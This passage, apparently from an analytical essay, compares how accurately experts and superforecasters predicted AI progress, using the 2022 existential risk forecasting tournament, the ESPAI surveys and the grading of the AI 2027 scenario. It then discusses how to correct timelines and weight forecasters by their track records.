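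The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 offers a better comparison of experts and superforecasters, because both groups gave probabilities on the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
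|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on these four results, with an average log score of 1.55 against 2.60 for the superforecasters, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 resolved questions. The experts also expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did in other fields, and their climate forecasts were further off. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. The experts' lead on AI may therefore come partly from a general optimism about technology that happened to be more accurate there.

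The median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation, but it didn't clearly beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend.

### Using a record to adjust a forecast

If a group's forecasts have consistently been too early or too late, an analyst can lengthen or shorten its timelines to correct for this. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did this with their own scenario of very rapid progress in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace they had described, and raised that estimate to about 75% in July 2026. At that pace, an event that the scenario puts two years away would take about 2.7 years (2 / 0.75).

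The size of the correction depends on how the analyst averages. In the original grading, averages over categories of prediction ranged from 58% to 66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Dividing the two-year wait by these figures gives 2.4 to 3.4 years. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, so they don't simply extend the past pace.

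The ESPAI needs different corrections for different fields. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years to solve an unsolved maths problem, but it took about three. The 2016 respondents were too optimistic about how soon AI could do laundry. Levermore found that by 2023 AI had beaten expectations in text and coding but fallen behind them in robotics and game playing. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the slowest fields, and the error on mathematics is weak evidence about those.

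An analyst can also give more weight to forecasters with better records. One way is to start with equal weights and multiply each by the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. On the Olympiad result alone, the experts' weight in the tournament becomes

8.6 / (8.6 + 2.3) = 79%.

Multiplying the probabilities each group gave the four AI results gives the experts about 65 times the weight of the superforecasters, or over 98% of the total. This calculation assumes that the results are independent, but better language models helped to produce all four. Someone who underestimated those models would miss on every result, so the four results are closer to one surprise than to four separate ones.

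Weighting individual ESPAI respondents would be much harder, because each person forecast only about four tasks in 2023. In Levermore's data, the Brier scores of single tasks have a standard deviation of about 0.3, so an average over four tasks has a standard error of about 0.15, which would hide most real differences in skill.

### From short-range scores to HLMI

Checking only the milestones that have already happened can make forecasts look too late, because the earliest arrivals are counted first. Suppose forecasters give each of ten tasks a 50% chance of being achieved within ten years, and five take five years while the other five take 20. After six years, every task with a known date has taken half the forecast time, so the forecasts look much too late. After ten years, half of the tasks have been achieved, which matches the forecast. Levermore avoided this bias by scoring all 32 tasks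 at one date.

Part of Todd's comparison could reveal errors in only one direction. In October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low, but nobody could yet show that it was too high. The 2023 survey has the same problem. Its respondents expected it to take 17 years before AI could wire a house, so after three years that forecast could have proved too long, but not too short.

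We will learn little about the accuracy of the HLMI forecasts for years. The 2023 survey gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. If it hasn't arrived by then, that forecast will have a Brier score of 0.01, while a sceptic's forecast of 1% will have a score of 0.0001 (lower is better). This would be only weak evidence for the sceptic's view, because the sceptic gave that outcome a 99% probability and the survey gave it 90%.

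The tournament provides no evidence that people who forecast the near term accurately are also more reliable about the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risks. The two main groups were about equally accurate on the resolved questions, yet in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* their median dates for advanced AI are 14 years apart. For such distant questions, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. This can encourage careful answers, but it can't show which of them are right.

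More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the correct outcome nine times the probability that superforecasters did. If he does not, the Brier scores will be 0.0001 for superforecasters and 0.0081 for experts, and the two groups' accuracy will be almost as hard to tell apart as before.
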